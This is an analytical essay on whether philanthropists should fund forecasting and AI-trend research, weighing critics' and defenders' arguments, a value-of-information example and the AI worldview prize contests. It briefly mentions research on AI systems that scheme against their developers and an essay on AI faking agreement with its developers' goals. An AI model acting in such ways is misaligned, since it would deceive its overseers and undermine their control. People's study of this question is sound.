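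The same essay lists work worth doing on either view, including technical alignment research and bringing more thoughtful people into AI companies and governments. This complicates the supporters' case, because a funder that can find many grants that are good under every plausible answer has less need to know which answer is right.

### Why others do not pay

In the 2021 essay *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky called it scary that no field of experts studied when transformative AI would come. The question draws on computing, neuroscience, economics and history, and no job or degree qualifies anyone to answer it. Karnofsky thought answering it was more like forecasting an election than doing academic political science, so no university department was an obvious home for it. AI researchers had some of the relevant knowledge, but relying on them alone would be like relying on solar or oil companies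 to forecast climate change.

Karnofsky didn't want funders to wait for the missing field. Drawing on reports that Open Philanthropy had produced to guide its own grants, he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, and argued that this was enough to act on. This can be read as evidence that such research is valuable, since a handful of reports supported a major strategic choice. It also suggests that the first reports may have been worth far more than later ones.

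Economists have a standard explanation for why a field like this might not develop on its own. Published information is a public good, because one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others, and it is hard to charge readers for what they can get free. So each potential buyer does best to let someone else pay.

Tereick (2024), Open Philanthropy's head of forecasting, offered this explanation in February 2024 in the discussion under *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, after readers of the programme's launch announcement asked why there was no large market for forecasts if they were so useful. Tereick replied that forecasting can be presumed useful because more accurate information leads to better decisions. Tereick added that model-based forecasting was already a large industry in finance, marketing and sport, but that it was probably harder to make judgmental forecasting succeed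 in the same way, and "free-riding" might explain why nobody had paid to work out how. Tereick also confirmed that Open Philanthropy had made past grants partly to inform its own decisions.

In defending the programme, Tereick agreed that judgmental forecasting had been less successful than one might have expected ten years earlier. The main example of influence was the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Tereick said it had changed some people's beliefs and, through them, careers and the allocation of money, but gave no figures. Tereick expected that if the programme looked successful in five to ten years, hard thinking about what forecasts add to decisions would have been crucial.

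Free-riding accounts well for the lack of private money for basic research on methods, which any competitor could copy, but it does not explain why a bank or a ministry would decline to buy a confidential forecast on a question of its own. One reader, writing as SuperDuperForecasting, argued that customers would pay consultants' rates for forecasts they found useful. Told that Vladimir Putin has a 26% chance of losing power within two years, the reader noted, someone may well reply "so what?", because the number leaves out what would follow for Russia or Ukraine. Another reader, Michael Dickens, suggested that executives avoid forecasts because they gain little personally from a good prediction and bear all the embarrassment of a bad one. If he is right, forecasts could be valuable to a company even though nobody in it wants to order them.

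Epoch AI sells some of its work and gives the rest away, so its sources of income offer a partial test of whether the free work is a public good. It aims to charge clients at least what industry consultants would and puts any profit back into its work, mainly to subsidise public research. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) describes studies commissioned by a British research agency and a biosecurity funder. Each received a short private report on its own strategic questions, and Epoch AI released the underlying data to everyone. Clients will evidently pay for answers to their own questions, but most of Epoch AI's money still comes from grants and donations, as one would expect if the free work is a public good.

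### Data that rival camps can share

Supporters also argue that people who disagree about what to do may still accept the same trend data, provided that the organisation producing it takes no side. Epoch AI does no lobbying and makes no policy recommendations. If a government wanted to regulate every developer that trained a model using more than a set amount of compute, Epoch AI might estimate how many developers the rule would cover and how far the threshold would have to rise over time to keep that number small. Both supporters and opponents of the rule could use these estimates.

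Its former staff show how wide the disagreement can be. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder, left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers. Another co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which produces data for automating people's jobs. Open Philanthropy dealt with a similar range of opinion. In 2024 it said that it had no institutional view on AI and that its programme staff and grantees often disagreed. Scored forecasts are also useful in that situation because they give colleagues who disagree a record of who has been right.

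A reputation for neutrality is easy to damage. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and was the only AI company with access to it. At first, Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who asked. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, later called this a mistake, conceded that OpenAI's access had reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models, and promised to disclose funders in future.

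Neutral data also helps people whose plans the funder opposes. A donor who gave Epoch AI a token sum through Manifund, a website where individuals direct charitable grants, expected better information to help with misuse, misalignment and social change, but worried that it might also draw more people into a race to build powerful AI or increase the pressure on those who found they were behind. However, a country that learns it is ahead may feel able to slow down. In the late 1950s many American politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles, and the United States built more of its own. The donor guessed that the harm was small, because most important people already knew that AI mattered. Since this is only a guess, it is uncertain whether publishing the research does more good than harm, which is the kind of uncertainty Muehlhauser hoped research would reduce.

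When research is broad, it can also be hard to notice that it has no particular use. Someone deciding whether to found a company can estimate the likely returns and compare them with a salary. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that AI forecasting has seldom been tied to a decision in this way and has instead aimed at a "holistic understanding" of the field. It gives the example of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, where one of the first questions was how many language-processing papers would be posted online. A milder form of this criticism applies to Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for forecasting tools. Coefficient Giving was mainly interested in high-stakes decisions, especially those about global catastrophic risks, but it expected only a minority of the funded projects to work on such risks directly.

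Ozzie Gooen, the founder of QURI, answered this kind of criticism in the 2024 discussion by comparing forecasting to accounting, which rarely leads to one big, clear decision but steers an organisation in better directions. Gooen still thought that much of Metaculus and at least 95% of the prediction market Manifold were useless. The comparison also sets a demanding standard, because accountants prepare particular figures for managers, lenders and tax offices who have asked for them and will act on them. It is hard to say who had asked for a count of language-processing papers or would act on it.

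## The case for stopping, and the case for funding only part of it

Marcus Abramovitch thinks funders should stop paying for forecasting, although he is good at it himself. He was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and has won a mid-five-figure sum on Polymarket, a commercial market where people bet real money on future events. He points out that he would gain status if people came to see forecasting as useful. He now works at Mechanize, which former Epoch AI staff started, and makes charitable grants, with a special interest in animal welfare.

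His essay, *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, drew long replies from people who work in the field. Most defended some kinds of forecasting but conceded that others had received too much money.

Abramovitch is criticizing a narrower kind of forecasting than his title suggests. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, asked him what he meant by forecasting. Abramovitch answered that he mostly meant the kind Tetlock made famous, in which many people each spend a little time on a precisely worded question. He also has doubts about *AI 2027*, but he did not set out to argue against such work. His essay does not discuss trend data such as Epoch AI's.

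### A tool in search of a problem

Supporters often start by asking how forecasting could lead to better decisions. Abramovitch thinks this is a mistake, because someone who starts with forecasting can always find a problem it might plausibly help with. He thinks they should start with a problem and compare ways to solve it. Someone who wants to reduce malaria, for example, compares bed nets, vaccines and drugs, and picks whichever works best. He likens the interest in forecasting to the enthusiasm for blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies.

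Several people replied that every decision already rests on a forecast. A grantmaker who funds a project is predicting that it will work, and it seems better to make that prediction explicit and check it later. This is true, but it only shows that accurate beliefs are useful, not that paying for more forecasts is a good way to get them. Abramovitch says that forecasting has not been useful enough to justify its cost, though he does not deny that it can be useful.

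Others blamed poor distribution. One reader argued that seat belts and childproof medicine caps worked from the start but did little good until people campaigned for their use. Abramovitch replied that investors should avoid a start-up whose founders say their product only needs better marketing, and he noted that chatbots spread almost as soon as companies announced them.

The experience of Cultivate Labs, which sells forecasting software, helps explain the slow adoption. Its founder says the company and its predecessor have worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks since 2006. According to the founder, clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers ignored the results, and none cancelled because the forecasts were inaccurate. Managers disregarded accurate forecasts of product demand and budget overruns when acting on them would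 have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

The founder has a product to defend, but if this account is right, Abramovitch is wrong to infer from low adoption that the forecasts are worthless. Funders who paid for greater accuracy were also wrong about what was holding forecasting back. The comparison with seat belts is imperfect, because governments could make people wear them but nobody can make a manager act on a probability.

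### What the money bought

Public records support only about half of Abramovitch's overall figure of nearly $100 million, though he says he took his totals for individual organisations from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets. The recorded funding comes to about $48 million: about $44 million counted by Open Philanthropy, $1.6 million from its AI budget that it left out of that count, and $2 million that the FTX Future Fund reported for the Swift Centre, a British group of professional forecasters.

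Smaller funders and investors would have had to supply the other $52 million. Some of them funded forecasting, but the Long-Term Future Fund, for example, gave less than $35 million across all its causes. Adding Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI up to March 2026 would bring the total to about $72 million. But the essay makes no case against Epoch AI's work, so counting those grants as waste would be inconsistent.

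The essay also named the Swift Centre among groups that had received millions. A staff member replied that it had not, and that most of its income came from clients who wanted forecasts for their own decisions. Abramovitch accepted the correction, perhaps too readily. Open Philanthropy's *Swift Centre Forecasting Workshops* records a $200,000 grant, and its *Swift Centre Alternative Protein Forecasting* records a $115,200 contract, both in addition to the FTX money. The correction would be right if the centre never received some of the FTX money or had to return some of it after the bankruptcy.

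Another reader put annual spending at less than $2 million in animal welfare and perhaps $10 million in work on AI and the long-term future, reaching $10 million only by including projects such as *AI 2027* and METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The $10 million estimate looks low, because the Forecasting Fund's grants for 2025 come to about $9.2 million excluding METR and *AI 2027*, even with its largest award spread over three years.

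Even $48 million should have produced visible results. In other areas of philanthropy, Abramovitch can point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation, and AI laws that passed or nearly passed. But he knows of hardly any case in which a forecast demonstrably improved an important decision.

Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute and therefore has an interest in the answer, replied that the institute's influence on AI companies and governments was mostly confidential. He also thought Abramovitch had chosen the wrong comparison, because the institute resembles a think tank or Our World in Data, a website that publishes global statistics, and such organisations have diffuse effects that nobody measures well. Rosenberg admitted that the impact so far was "far from the dream" he had long had for it.

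He is right that bed nets are an unfair standard for research, but his reply gives outsiders little basis for judging the institute's work. One of the institute's measures is its number of prominent citations, which shows that people read its work but not that it improved their decisions. Rosenberg said the institute had shown the details mainly to its funders and let them assess the value. The largest of those funders gave the institute $10 million in 2025 and closed its own forecasting programme a year later, so its decisions are mixed evidence of the work's value.

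A related discussion, *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?*, debated what would count as success. One participant wanted to count only decisions that forecasts had "determined", in the way that the discovery that lead is poisonous caused governments to ban leaded petrol. A defender of forecasting listed officials, AI companies and philanthropists who had used it to "inform" decisions, and said that anyone who dismissed a 1–2% shift in a decision should be equally sceptical of most other research.

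Neither test works well, because very little research determines a decision by itself, while almost any report that an official has read can be said to inform one. Cultivate Labs' founder suggests a more practical approach in which leaders agree in advance how a forecast will change what they do. If they then act differently than they would have without the forecast, outsiders can see that it mattered.

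### Bets that did not pay off

Open Philanthropy was known for "hits-based giving", accepting that most grants will fail for the chance that a few may succeed enormously. Abramovitch agrees that forecasting was a reasonable bet on those terms. But the approach only works if funders stop funding the bets that fail, and he suspects that forecasting kept its funding because it had become part of the culture of effective altruism.

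Lerner, the research director at Founders Pledge, replied in a personal capacity that it was too early to tell whether the work was useful. That is a fair defence of the Forecasting Research Institute, which was a little over three years old when Abramovitch wrote. Rosenberg says that most targeted efforts to make forecasts useful to decision-makers are about as recent. It is a weak defence of another general forecasting platform, because funders have had 15 years to find uses for the basic technique since Tetlock's team entered its first government tournament in 2011.

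There may already have been some hits. In the 2024 discussion of Open Philanthropy's new programme, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed that work on AI timelines had moved more altruistic money in recent years than any other research. After Abramovitch's essay, a Swift Centre forecaster asked why *AI 2027* and Ajeya Cotra's reports should not count as successes. But these works are long arguments by a few specialists. If they are hits, they support funding more work of that kind but do little to justify platforms where thousands of people enter probabilities.

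Abramovitch is not sure that *AI 2027* was a success. He expects many of its predictions to fail even if they are given twice as long, and fears that people who work on AI safety will then look like the boy who cried wolf. In the scenario, robots have filled large parts of the ocean by early 2030. Abramovitch offered to bet that they would occupy less than 20% of it at the end of 2032. Lifland thought they had about a one-in-three chance of reaching 20%. People who disagree this much about the pace of AI will also disagree about whether a dramatic scenario informs or misleads the public.

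A grant can be worth making even if earlier grants to the same programme had poor results. One reader imagined that $100 million of grants had produced $10 million of value, and that another $10 million would raise the total value to $30 million. The new money would return twice its cost, even though the programme as a whole would still have produced less value than it cost. The arithmetic is correct, but a funder needs a reason to expect the next grant to do so much better than the earlier ones.

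Rosenberg's reason is that AI may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. Policy staff could then ask exactly the question they care about and supply confidential documents. AI programs have improved quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters had led them by a large margin in each quarterly comparison up to May. The professionals no longer had a clear lead over a team of the best programs in the summer contest, according to Wilson's later report.

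Cheap forecasts would also make some grants unnecessary. If AI companies are going to produce good AI forecasters anyway, a philanthropist can wait and spend the money elsewhere. People who know which questions to ask and managers who will act on the answers would still be scarce, which favours funding them over funding more human forecasts.

### Whether commercial markets make grants unnecessary

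Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions of dollars, and Abramovitch puts trading on all prediction markets at around $500 billion a year. He concludes that philanthropists no longer need to pay for platforms. He also sees the boom as a test that forecasting failed, because almost everyone important has now heard of prediction markets, yet their main use is betting on sport.

Commercial prediction markets provide some public benefits at no cost to philanthropists. In 2016, several prominent news outlets gave Hillary Clinton about a 99% chance of winning the presidency. One reader thought journalists had since become more careful, largely because they could cite market prices. Markets also react quickly during wars and other crises.

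Prediction markets work much less well for the questions that matter most to funders worried about catastrophic risk. Suppose the market price implies a 2% chance of an AI disaster by 2036, and a trader thinks the chance is 1%. A contract that pays $1 if there is no disaster costs 98 cents and is worth 99 cents to the trader, who would therefore expect to gain about 1% over ten years. A savings account that pays 4% a year would return 48%, so the trader has no reason to correct the price. If the disaster were bad enough, people who had bet on it would never collect.

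Rosenberg adds that markets have no good way to estimate a policy's effects, such as how far a particular safeguard would reduce cyberattacks. Traders also have a reason to keep their arguments secret, whereas a paid panel can be asked to explain its reasoning. Officials can cite a panel of recognised experts in government reports more easily than a betting price. Rosenberg has a financial interest in this argument because his institute sells what he says the markets lack, but the problems with distant and unlikely events follow from how the contracts work.

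Betting also does harm. Traders win money from other traders, some of whom are addicted. Even a Swift Centre forecaster who had worked for a prediction market was no longer sure that such markets did more good than harm, given the bankruptcies and domestic violence associated with gambling. These harms alone might make a funder hesitate to subsidise prediction markets.

The commercial boom has therefore weakened the case for grants to general-purpose platforms, at least for popular questions that will resolve soon, but it has done little to replace research on distant, unlikely or confidential questions. The Swift Centre took a similar view in its reply to Abramovitch, and supported spending some hundreds of thousands of dollars to keep a core platform such as Metaculus running as a public good. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's last platform grant to Metaculus was $2.75 million.

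### The appeal of the game

Abramovitch thinks forecasting is a trap because it is fun. A player can spend an evening moving a market from 57% to 53% and feel that the world has become better informed. Abramovitch also enjoys board games, but he does not claim that they do any good. He estimates that effective altruists and their friends have put thousands of person-years into forecasting.

The complaint dates back to at least February 2024, when Open Philanthropy announced its forecasting programme. A reader called Grayden wrote that forecasting appealed to effective altruists because so many of them were curious people with scientific training who liked games. Readers gave the comment a higher score than the announcement. Another reader observed that thousands of people knew forecasting only through competitions designed for their enjoyment. These people could not see whether officials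 read the reports from INFER, a forecasting platform Open Philanthropy had funded, or whether the forecasts arrived in time to be useful.

Habryka replied that effective altruists had been interested in forecasting long before there were platforms with points and rankings. This counters the claim that the platforms created the interest, but they may still have affected how people spent their time. Lifland, who has an excellent record as a forecaster, admitted that he had been "somewhat addicted" to Metaculus and then to Manifold.

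It is less clear that the fun distorted funders' judgment. Forecasting received about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending and had two full-time staff, which does not suggest excessive enthusiasm. Stronger evidence would be money going to whatever participants enjoy. In 2024 Abramovitch complained that forecasting funding had gone overwhelmingly to community platforms, and that he could not find any grant that paid, for example, three small teams to compete on AI timelines. Tereick replied that this was "directionally true" but exaggerated.

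The grants support Tereick's point. The Forecasting Research Institute, which is not a platform, received almost as much as Metaculus and the Maryland laboratory combined. Open Philanthropy's records include a $150,000 grant to the institute for a project that brought together forecasters who disagreed about AI.

The games may also help employers find talented people. Joel Becker, another former leader on Manifold, went on to do research at METR, and a lawyer who had done well on Metaculus said this led to work with Epoch AI. Sceptics answered that able people would probably have succeeded anyway, and that few organisations had deliberately used forecasting to recruit. Finding talent is a real benefit, but a funder could get it from a few contests with modest prizes.

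### Depth instead of crowds

In 2024, Lifland had already argued for funding only some kinds of forecasting. He thought most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants had much lower expected value than its AI safety grants, and that the platforms it funded had shown little public benefit for their cost. He excluded Epoch AI from this criticism. Lifland was affiliated with Sage and the forecasting group Samotsvety. He later said he had probably overstated some of his points.

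Lifland's main reason was that effective altruists expected too much of superforecasters. He guessed that 30–60% of people who worked full-time on AI safety could earn the title if they took the time. He also doubted that general forecasting skill would transfer to specialised questions. Choosing a chess move involves predicting which move will lead to a win, but nobody would prefer a superforecaster to a grandmaster for that task. Similarly, he would trust an experienced grantmaker over a superforecaster to predict whether a grant will succeed. Superforecasters have proved themselves mainly on short-term geopolitical questions, and he did not know whether long-term questions about AI were more like geopolitics or chess.

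Among the kinds of grant he found most promising, he ranked AI tools for forecasting and reasoning first. Forecasts of specific AI dangers by people with both technical knowledge and a strong record came second, especially forecasts that could inform AI companies' safety rules. Large-prize tournaments on AI came third, although he thought earlier ones had improved almost no important decisions. He ranked fourth the search for questions on which AI safety researchers disagreed and whose answers would change their priorities.

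By 2026 Lifland had moved further from crowd forecasts. He preferred both scenarios such as *AI 2027* and Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations, which he valued more for new ways of thinking about AI than for their numbers. He still expected crowd forecasts to become more useful as advanced AI came closer, because forecasters would have better trends to extrapolate and could state the important questions more precisely.

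This preference makes the work harder to evaluate, because funders can score a probability but not a way of thinking. Readers may find a scenario illuminating even if its dates are badly wrong, so its writers can defend it whatever happens. Lifland is also defending his own work. If he is right about where the value lies, funders will need some other way to check it, such as asking writers to publish predictions that can be scored alongside the scenario.

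### Better reasoning in general

Gooen agreed with much of Lifland's criticism but wanted funders to replace "forecasting" with the broader goal of improving people's wisdom and intelligence, mostly through ambitious software that used AI. Given $50 million, he would first have paid for research on what to fund. He wanted to know, for example, whether it was better to improve the reasoning of effective altruists or of everyone else, and how forecasting compared with training in rational thinking.

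He thought it unfair to compare forecasting with AI safety, which had more time to develop. Forecasting had perhaps 30 full-time technical staff in organisations that effective altruists might fund. He suggested that the movement could spend 5–30% of its resources on internal research and evaluation, with about a fifth of that (1–6% of the total) for developing new methods.

Lifland doubted that more research on priorities would help as much as trying projects and learning from them. He and Gooen also differed on how much to trust current plans. Gooen worried that effective altruists were making enormous decisions about AI with too little humility, and he thought better reasoning was worth a delay. Lifland gave artificial superintelligence a roughly 15% chance of arriving by about 2027, and his median estimate was the late 2030s. An earlier arrival would leave less time for better reasoning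 to help.

Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for AI forecasting and reasoning tools came close to what both men had asked for. But the organization wound down the fund less than three weeks after applications closed, so the idea was never properly tested.

### Institutions and particular decisions

Lerner, a superforecaster, divides the grants into four kinds. Some fund calibration, meaning research on making forecasts more accurate. Others fund diffusion, which includes new platforms and other efforts to popularise forecasting. A third group builds capacity by establishing forecasting inside influential institutions. The last supports public goods, meaning organisations whose forecasts many people find useful.

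Lerner thinks further spending on calibration is probably not worthwhile. He knows of no important institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 63% than to one of 65%. The gain in accuracy is also tiny. If the true probability is 65%, a forecaster who says 63% has an expected Brier score of 0.2279, compared with 0.2275 for one who says 65%. The argument is weaker for rare disasters, where a two-point increase from 1% to 3% triples the expected harm.

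Lerner prefers to build capacity because he thinks the process of forecasting is worth more than the numbers it produces. He investigated Founders Pledge's latest large grant in the area, which started a forecasting practice at a think tank on international security. Nearly everyone he spoke to regarded good forecasts as almost a by-product. To make a forecast, analysts have to agree on a useful question, break their reasoning into steps and state their disagreements openly. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* describes what is probably the same grant, for a programme at the International Institute for Strategic Studies that aims to establish forecasting methods within NATO governments.

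If the benefit comes from the process, though, a good Brier score does not prove that the grant worked. Founders Pledge would need to show that the analysts gave better advice than before, and it cannot do that with interviews held to decide on a grant.

Eva Vivalt, an economist involved with the Social Science Prediction Platform, favours forecasts made for a particular task. She would no longer run an experiment without them. The number of participants a study needs depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. If the expected effect is half as large, they need about four times as many people. A few forecasts from colleagues can therefore keep researchers from running an expensive study that is too small to detect the effect.

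A sceptic in the discussion said that asking three smart people was more useful than consulting a crowd. Vivalt answered that this was also forecasting, and that research had shown how to do it well. Five forecasts capture much of the benefit of a crowd. In her own work, averaging people's forecasts cut the squared error by about 60%, and small adjustments cut the remainder by about 60% again, to about 16% of its original level. Another reader pointed out that her forecasters tend to know the subject well, and that a public platform might do worse on technical questions.

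Vivalt agreed with Abramovitch about most of the projects he probably had in mind, but thought his title was far too broad. She could think of institutions interested in forecasts whose combined spending was more than $100 billion a year, though she expected the vast majority of interested organisations to do nothing substantial with them. She was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. She said that if economists were not using forecasts more a year later, that would be evidence for Abramovitch's view. Abramovitch called her platform one of the more interesting uses of forecasting but doubted that many people would adopt it.

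A staff member at the Swift Centre said that forecasting had probably received too much money, nearly all of it for the wrong things, and that helping institutions apply it "was just never funded". The last claim is overstated. Open Philanthropy gave the centre itself $200,000 for workshops for British policymakers, and gave $8 million for the Maryland platforms, which were meant to answer policymakers' questions. But the workshops received only a fortieth as much as the platforms, so the complaint is a fair description of priorities.

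Direct work with governments is also expensive. The founder of Cultivate Labs, which has taken part in some projects funded by effective altruists, says that a team needs former senior officials just to get a meeting with the right American officials. Contracts then take months, and some prove impossible to sign. A funder who wants forecasts to change decisions may have to pay for years of this work before seeing any result.

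### What each position would fund

One critic noted that little of Rosenberg's defence remained without its arguments about AI, and said his institute should therefore compete with other AI safety projects for money. Rosenberg largely agreed. He wants "AI measurement" to have its own place in AI grantmaking, alongside technical safety and governance. Such projects already face that competition because Coefficient Giving has closed its forecasting programme. Abramovitch welcomed the closure but still expected at least $5 million a year in forecasting grants in 2026 and 2027.

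The remaining disagreements are partly about facts. Vivalt's trial could show whether people decide differently when they have forecasts. Contests between AI specialists and generalists could test Lifland's doubts about superforecasters. It will be harder to learn whether forecasting improves an institution's judgment, because few institutions keep records of how they made decisions before they used forecasts.

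| Position | Would fund | Would cut or put last | Factual question it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch | Other causes, with forecasting left as a hobby | Platforms, tournaments and tools | Have past grants led to better decisions? |
| Rosenberg | Expert panels, forecasts of policy effects, AI forecasters | Reliance on betting markets | Did the confidential uses improve decisions? |
| Lifland | In-depth AI research, scenarios, AI reasoning tools | General platforms and crowd forecasts | Does knowledge of AI matter more than general forecasting skill? |
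| Gooen | Software for better reasoning, research on what to fund | Most academic forecasting research | Will better reasoning arrive in time to affect AI? |
| Lerner | Forecasting practices inside influential institutions | Small gains in accuracy | Does the process improve judgment, apart from the numbers? |
| Vivalt | Forecasts built into particular decisions, basic research | Platforms that can support themselves | Do people who receive forecasts decide differently? |
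| Swift Centre | Direct work with decision-makers, a small sum for core platforms | Most new platforms and research | Will institutions act on forecasts if they get help? |

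## How much the information is worth to a funder

Economists measure the value of information by the choices it improves. A funder can work out the expected payoff of the best grant it could make today, and the expected payoff of the best grant it could make after reading some research. The gap between the two is what the research is worth to it:

Value of information = expected payoff of the best choice after the research − expected payoff of the best choice without it

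To find the first term, the funder picks the best grant for each answer the research might give, then averages the payoffs, weighting each by the probability of that answer. The value of the information is never below zero, because the funder can always ignore the research. It is zero if the funder would make the same grant whatever the answer. The research is worth buying only if its value exceeds its cost.

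### A worked example

In this example, a funder is choosing between slow-building work, such as doctoral training, and urgent work, such as tests of existing AI models. The funder thinks there is a 40% chance that timelines are short, meaning that transformative AI will arrive before the slow work has had time to produce results. All the payoffs are invented.

| Grant | Payoff if timelines are short (40%) | Payoff if timelines are long (60%) | Expected payoff |
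|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-building work | 2 | 10 | 6.8 |
| Urgent work | 8 | 5 | 6.2 |

Without research, the funder picks the slow work and expects 6.8. If it could learn the truth in advance, it would pick urgent work when timelines were short and slow work when they were long, for an average of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 10 = 9.2. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 9.2 − 6.8 = 2.4.

Suppose instead that the funder can hire forecasters who are right 70% of the time. In 100 such situations, timelines are short in 40, and the forecasters say so in 28 of them. Timelines are long in the other 60, but the forecasters wrongly predict short ones in 18. The funder does best by choosing urgent work when they predict short timelines and slow work when they predict long ones. Its average payoff is then (28 × 8 + 18 × 5 + 12 × 2 + 42 × 10) / 100 = 7.58, so the forecasts are worth 0.78.

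If payoffs rise in proportion to the money spent, the funder could pay up to about 10% of its budget for these forecasts. Spending the remaining 90% on better choices would yield 0.9 × 7.58, or about 6.8, the same as spending the whole budget without forecasts.

Forecasters who are right 55% of the time are worth nothing to this funder, even though they do better than chance. Urgent work becomes the better choice only when the probability of short timelines passes 5/11, or about 45.5%. When these forecasters predict short timelines, the funder's estimate rises from 40% to only 44.9%, so it would fund the slow work whatever they predicted. Forecasts start to have value at an accuracy of about 56%, and each percentage point beyond that adds 0.054.

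The calculation assumes that the funder acts on what it learns. Suppose it follows forecasters who are right 70% of the time in only one case out of five, perhaps because it has already promised to renew its old grants, and otherwise funds the slow work. Its expected payoff rises only from 6.8 to 6.96, and the most it should pay for the forecasts falls to about 2% of its budget. The forecasts would lose the same amount of value if their accuracy dropped from 70% to about 58% and the funder always followed them.

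Forecasts are also worth less to a funder that already has good ones. Adding a second team that is as accurate as the first and fully independent of it raises the payoff only from 7.58 to 7.71, so the second team is worth about a sixth as much as the first. If the two teams disagree, their predictions cancel out and the funder is back at 40%. In practice, forecasters read each other's work and share some of their mistakes, which makes a second team even less useful. This supports the suspicion that Open Philanthropy's first reports on AI timelines were worth far more than later ones.

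Grants that do well in any situation have a similar effect. If the funder could also choose a third programme that yields 7.5 whether timelines are short or long, it could expect 7.5 without any research, and the value of the first team's forecasts would fall by half, to 0.39.

Each year of Coefficient Giving's renewal for Epoch AI costs at most 2.3% of the AI safety commitments Coefficient Giving expects to make in 2026. In the two-programme example, a funder that spent this share on the 70% forecasts would break even if it followed them about one time in five. Research at that price could therefore pay for itself even if it left most of the funder's decisions unchanged. This doesn't show whether the renewal is good value, because nobody knows the real payoffs and Epoch AI has many other readers.

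### The Future Fund's offer to change its mind

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI. Its staff believed outsiders had not examined their assumptions closely enough. The fund strongly suspected that at least one of three things was true: AI risk was a "misguided sideshow", it deserved even more attention, or the fund was working on the wrong parts of the problem. It said that finding out would change how it allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)".

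The main prizes concerned three probabilities involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the fund defined roughly as AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less. "Catastrophe" in the table means that humanity loses control of AGI and goes extinct or loses most of its potential.

| Proposition | Starting estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
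| Catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by the start of 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by the start of 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

Nick Beckstead, a member of the fund's staff, made the starting estimates, relying heavily on Open Philanthropy's reports. He described the estimates as fair betting odds, not as the output of a tested model.

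The fund also offered smaller prizes, including $200,000 for an analysis that became the standard reference on one of the questions and $50,000 for each of the three most informative entries. A panel of superforecasters would review some of the entries and could recommend extra awards. The fund recognised that entrants might not trust people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk to admit that this had been a mistake.

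The fund set its thresholds far from its starting estimates because large changes would have "much clearer consequences" for its work and be easier to recognise. An essay that moved Beckstead from 20% to 22% would not have won a main prize, just as the 55% forecasters earn nothing in the worked example. No other funder of this research has come as close to publishing the point at which it would change its plans.

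But the fund did not say what it would do at any of the thresholds. If its probability of AGI by 2043 had risen to 45%, it would presumably have increased some grants and reduced others, but without knowing which, nobody could calculate what the change of view was worth or whether $500,000 was a sensible price. The price was still small compared with the money at stake. If a better estimate had made $100 million of grants 1% more effective, it would have been worth $1 million.

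The prize also rewarded persuasion, whereas a forecast has value to a funder only if it tends to be right. A persuasive but mistaken essay could have moved Beckstead's estimate from 20% to 45%, won $500,000 and made the fund's grants worse. The superforecasters could not have prevented this, because they could add awards but not block them.

The contest never paid out. After FTX collapsed that November, Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying that the fund's staff had resigned and that payment now seemed very unlikely.

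### Open Philanthropy's contest in 2023

Open Philanthropy revived the idea the following March with much smaller prizes. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) called the new contest the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's competition. They hoped that people who had started essays for the first contest would publish them. Entrants could write about either of two Future Fund questions, the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070.

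An anonymous panel of staff from the global health and long-term sides of the organisation judged the contest. Under the rules Open Philanthropy (2023) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, changing a judge's beliefs counted for 67% of the marks and clarifying the underlying concepts for 33%. The rules did not connect changes in belief to changes in spending.

The judges' own estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, which were also the two points at which the Future Fund had said its thinking would change significantly. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%, a wider range than the gap between the Future Fund's thresholds. Colleagues at Open Philanthropy therefore already disagreed by as much as the Future Fund thought would justify moving hundreds of millions of dollars. Either Open Philanthropy's grants depended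 heavily on whose estimate prevailed, or they would have been much the same anywhere in the range, in which case a better estimate was worth little to the organisation.

One reader, David Thorstad, thought that most of the judges should be outside experts, because like-minded groups tend to reinforce their own opinions. Jason Schukraft, who helped run the contest, shared this worry but replied that the contest was meant to change the staff's thinking, which an outsider would find hard to represent. Using staff as judges makes sense if the aim is to affect decisions, since a funder's grants depend on its own beliefs, but it doesn't check whether those beliefs become more accurate.

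The 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest drew 135 entries, and the six winning essays shared $225,000 (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

| Prize | Winner | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment |
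| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI has less than a 1% chance of learning, by default, to fake agreement with its developers' goals |
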